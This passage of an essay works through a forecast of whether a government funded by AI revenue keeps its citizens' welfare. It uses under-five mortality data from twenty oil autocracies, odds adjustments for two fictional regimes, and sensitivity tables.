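So a democracy could plausibly reach AI abundance with safeguards like Norway's intact, but only if it also replaced the protection Norway gets from needing its people. Its best chance to replace that protection is while human soldiers and officials can still refuse to help a government that resists the change.

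## Turning the cases into a forecast

A forecaster can derive a probability from the oil record in five steps: define the outcome, count how often similar regimes have achieved it, convert the count into a starting probability, adjust for what is unusual about the regime in question, and allow for the differences between oil and AI. The worked example below uses real counts, but its two regimes are fictional and its adjustments are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably make differently.

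### Choosing the outcome and the population

Testing whether a country's under-five mortality is below its regional average gives strange results. The *Child Mortality Report 2025* (UN IGME, 2026), which contains the official UN estimates, puts the 2024 average for sub-Saharan Africa at 71.6 deaths per 1,000 live births, so Equatorial Guinea passes with 68.0. The average is so high partly because of Nigeria, where 30 per cent of the region's under-five deaths occur. Russia fails with only 5.2, because Europe's average is 4.5.

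A fixed limit avoids this problem. The example uses 25 deaths per 1,000, the United Nations target for every country by 2030. This limit suits poor and middle-income countries. Where the rate is already 4, a rise to 25 would be a catastrophe but would still pass the test, so a forecaster should set a stricter limit there.

The forecast also needs a date and a population. Here the date is twenty years after AI first supplies half of the government's revenue. The population is everyone who was a citizen at the start, including people who later lose their citizenship. Adding foreign residents could lower the probability a lot, since the regime might send them all home.

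### Counting the oil autocracies

The count includes a country if its oil rents were at least 9 per cent of GDP in the latest World Bank figure from 2014 or later, and if its voters couldn't replace the national government in 2024. The second condition is a judgment about each country. The Global Economy's ranking *Oil revenue* gives rents for 2021, and IndexMundi's *Oil rents (% of GDP)* fills the gaps for Kuwait (2019), Turkmenistan (2018) and Venezuela (2014). Setting the threshold at 9 per cent instead of 10 adds Russia and Turkmenistan, which also earn a lot from gas that these figures leave out.

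| Country | Oil rents, % of GDP | Under-five mortality, 2024 | Regional average | Below regional average? | 25 or lower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 28.3 | 49.0 | 71.6 | Yes | No |
| Chad | 16.8 | 97.3 | 71.6 | No | No |
| Republic of the Congo | 34.4 | 39.1 | 71.6 | Yes | No |
| Equatorial Guinea | 14.9 | 68.0 | 71.6 | Yes | No |
| Gabon | 15.6 | 32.6 | 71.6 | Yes | No |
| Algeria | 14.5 | 21.6 | 32.1 | Yes | Yes |
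| Libya | 56.4 | 9.8 | 32.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Azerbaijan | 21.0 | 17.9 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Bahrain | 10.9 | 8.8 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Kuwait | 42.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Oman | 23.5 | 10.3 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | 15.3 | 5.9 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7 | 6.0 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | 15.7 | 4.8 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | 18.3 | 11.3 | 32.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | 14.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 | Yes | Yes |
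| Turkmenistan | 9.6 | 39.0 | 17.0 | No | No |
| Brunei | 10.4 | 9.9 | 20.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | 9.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | No | Yes |
| Venezuela | 11.4 | 24.2 | 15.4 | No | Yes |

Fourteen of the twenty states meet the limit of 25 deaths per 1,000, and sixteen are below their regional average. The test is lenient, since Venezuela passes it despite years of hunger, though by less than one death per 1,000.

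The rule leaves out Iraq, Guyana and Timor-Leste, where elections decide who governs, though Iraq's are badly flawed. Only Iraq, at 21.8, has a rate of 25 or lower, so elections don't guarantee a pass. South Sudan depends heavily on oil but is missing from the 2021 ranking, and with a rate of 96.7 it would have failed. War and misrule make it harder to collect statistics, so gaps like this probably make oil autocracies look better than they are.

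Since misrule can raise oil's share of GDP, oil's share of government revenue would be a better way to choose cases. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the shift away from fossil fuels, counts 40 "petrostates", of which 17 get more than 40 per cent of government income from oil and gas. A forecaster with each country's figures should repeat the count using oil's share of revenue.

### From a count to a starting probability

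Fourteen out of twenty is 70 per cent. Small samples make extreme rates look more certain than they are, so a simple correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(14 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 68%

This still treats the twenty countries as independent, which they aren't. The six Gulf monarchies share a region, a period and the same foreign protectors, and they copied one another's welfare systems. If they count as a single success, nine of fifteen cases succeed and the probability becomes

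(9 + 1) / (15 + 2) = 59%

The failures aren't independent either. Five of the six are in central Africa, where malaria is common, and four of those five share a currency. Counting those five as one failure as well leaves nine successes in eleven cases, which gives 77 per cent. Smith and Waldner give another reason to be wary of a count that one region dominates. They find that since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, with mixed results in Africa and Southeast Asia.

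The example starts from 59 per cent because the evidence that the Gulf rulers copied each other is stronger than any similar evidence for central Africa. But nine successes in fifteen cases are compatible with a true rate between about 40 and 77 per cent.

### Two fictional regimes

Both regimes have 10 million citizens and AI rents of $20,000 per citizen a year, so money can't explain any difference between them.

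The constitutional regime has had one ruling party for decades, but its courts sometimes rule against the government and the government obeys. Before the AI revenue arrived, it passed a law giving every citizen a fixed share of that revenue. Its police and soldiers are still human. In the closed regime, the president's relatives control the AI company and its bank accounts, no court can overrule them, and AI systems do most of the surveillance and policing.

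Adjustments are easiest to make in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A probability of 59 per cent is odds of 1.43 to 1. Multiplying the odds by a factor above 1 raises the probability, but never past 100 per cent.

| Step | Constitutional regime | Closed regime |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1.43 (59%) | 1.43 (59%) |
| High rents per citizen | × 1.5 = 2.14 (68%) | × 1.5 = 2.14 (68%) |
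| Institutions before the revenue | × 3 = 6.43 (87%) | × 0.5 = 1.07 (52%) |
| Threat from an organised population | × 1 = 6.43 (87%) | × 0.4 = 0.43 (30%) |
| Share of today's citizens who keep their status | 98%, giving 85% | 85%, giving 26% |
| Discount for weak transfer to AI | 74% | 38% |

Each factor is relative to a typical oil autocracy. High rents get a modest factor because they let a ruler afford generosity but don't give him a reason for it. The factor of 3 for courts and a sharing rule is based on cases like Botswana and Norway, which are too few to measure it. The constitutional regime gets no bonus for facing a possible revolt, since many of the twenty oil autocracies have faced one too. The closed regime gets a penalty because automated policing reduces the fear of revolt, which Eibl and Hertog found was a motive for much oil-funded welfare. Their estimate of 15 percentage points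 is for secondary school enrolment, so it can't be added directly to the probability of meeting a mortality target.

The next row multiplies the probability by the share of today's citizens who will still be citizens. The estimate of that share for the closed regime is only 85 per cent, mainly because of Kuwait's revocations of citizenship. The calculation assumes that anyone who loses citizenship gets nothing.

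For the last row, let *p* be the estimate so far, *w* the weight the oil record deserves, and *f* the forecast one would make without any oil evidence. The final probability is

*w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · *f*

The constitutional regime still relies on human soldiers, as oil states do, so the oil record gets a weight of 0.7. The closed regime is less like any oil state, so the record gets a weight of only 0.5 there. With *f* at 50 per cent for both, the result is 74 per cent for the constitutional regime and 38 per cent for the closed one. The discount raises the closed regime's chance of a good outcome because weak evidence is a reason to be less sure of a bad outcome as well as a good one.

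### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Where the two regimes have different factors, it shows the range for the constitutional regime first.

| Assumption | Range tried | Constitutional regime | Closed regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40–77% | 66–79% | 32–46% |
| Factor for high rents | 1–3 | 71–79% | 34–45% |
| Factor for institutions | 1–5; 0.25–1 | 62–78% | 33–45% |
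| Factor for threats | 0.5–1.5; 0.1–1 | 67–77% | 29–47% |
| Share who remain citizens | 90–100%; 70–100% | 70–76% | 36–40% |
| Weight on the oil record | 0.4–0.9; 0.2–0.8 | 64–81% | 45–30% |
| Forecast without oil evidence | 10–90% | 62–86% | 18–58% |

The last assumption affects the forecast most for both regimes, and it is mainly a belief about how a ruler treats people who are neither useful nor dangerous. A forecaster who agrees with Drago and Laine that deprivation is the default might choose 10 per cent, while one who shares Seth Herd's confidence in secure rulers might choose 90. For the closed regime, moving from 10 to 90 changes the result by 40 percentage points, more than twice the effect of any other assumption. Better data on oil states would therefore narrow the forecast only a little.

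Several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction, so the final ranges should be wider than the range in any single row. About 50 to 90 per cent is reasonable for the constitutional regime, and 10 to 70 per cent for the closed one. The ranking is more reliable than either range, because the constitutional regime comes out ahead whenever both regimes get the same value of *f* from the range tried.

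### Errors that spoil these forecasts

If a forecast uses a single case, the choice of case decides the answer. Norway alone gives a success rate of 100 per cent, or 67 after the small-sample correction, while Equatorial Guinea alone gives 0, or 33. Even a balanced pair is misleading. Eibl and Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea because their outcomes were so different, which helps to find a cause but not to estimate how common each outcome is. A forecaster who names a favourite country before giving a rule for choosing countries has probably made this mistake.

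A forecaster can check whether one region dominates a count by removing each region in turn. Leaving out the Gulf monarchies lowers the starting probability from 68 to 56 per cent. Leaving out the five central African states raises it to 88 per cent, so this count depends more on them than on the Gulf.

Changing the outcome measure after seeing the data can also produce almost any result. Switching from the fixed limit to the regional average would have raised the uncorrected success rate from 70 to 80 per cent and reclassified Equatorial Guinea as a success. A forecaster should write down the test for success before checking which countries pass it.

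The forecast needs separate probabilities for welfare and political freedom, because none of the fourteen countries counted as successes lets its people vote the government out. For the closed regime, the probability of political freedom should be much lower than 38 per cent. The record of major oil producers since 1980 implies about a 14 per cent chance of democratisation over twenty years, before any reduction for automated policing. Even if the closed regime looks after its people, they will probably have no say in how it governs them.

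A list of today's autocracies has a related flaw, because it leaves out oil producers that have become democracies. Smith and Waldner point to Indonesia and Mexico, which democratised at the end of the last century. A forecaster who wants to estimate the chance of escaping dictatorship has to start with a list of autocracies from decades ago and follow every country on it.

Old data can hide neglect. According to UN IGME, the latest high-quality figure on child mortality in sub-Saharan African countries is 6.5 years old on average. The group estimates the years since then by extending the country's past trend and the global trend, without using data on income or health spending. A regime could close its clinics and its estimated death rate could still fall for years. A wide uncertainty interval, like Equatorial Guinea's, is a sign of this problem.

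Forecasters can count the same advantage twice. Independent courts protect people who organise against the government, so the factors for institutions and threats overlap. Twenty countries are too few to separate them, because even four yes-or-no conditions make sixteen combinations. Forecasters who arrive at probabilities very close to 0 or 100 per cent have often multiplied several versions of the same fact.

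### Signs that should change the forecast

| Sign | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|
| AI firms supply more than 40% of government revenue | Give the oil record more weight; the government now depends on rent as much as many petrostates do |
| Spending per school-age child falls while revenue rises | Lower the estimate; the regime may have stopped expecting to need educated people |
| A new law lets ministers revoke citizenship without appeal to a court | Lower the share who will remain citizens, even before anyone loses citizenship |
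| AI revenue goes into a fund with published accounts and a legal claim for each citizen | Raise the factor for institutions, especially if a court has enforced the claim |
| The government loses an important court case or election and obeys | Raise the factor for institutions |
| Police or soldiers give way to AI systems that answer to one office | Lower the factors for threats and institutions, and give the oil record less weight |
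| The government stops health surveys or punishes officials who publish bad figures | Lower the estimate and widen the range |

A rise in AI revenue gives the government more to share, so it isn't bad news by itself. It is more worrying when school spending per child falls at the same time. Total school spending is a poorer guide, since it can also fall when families have fewer children.

Changes in who can give or refuse orders should alter the forecast most. Suppose the constitutional regime replaces its police and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of government. The courts can still issue rulings but can no longer count on anyone to enforce them, so the factor for institutions falls from 3 to 1. The factor for threats falls from 1 to 0.4, and the weight on the oil record from 0.7 to 0.5. The forecast then drops from 74 to 48 per cent, although the sharing law is still in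 force and nobody has yet lost a payment.
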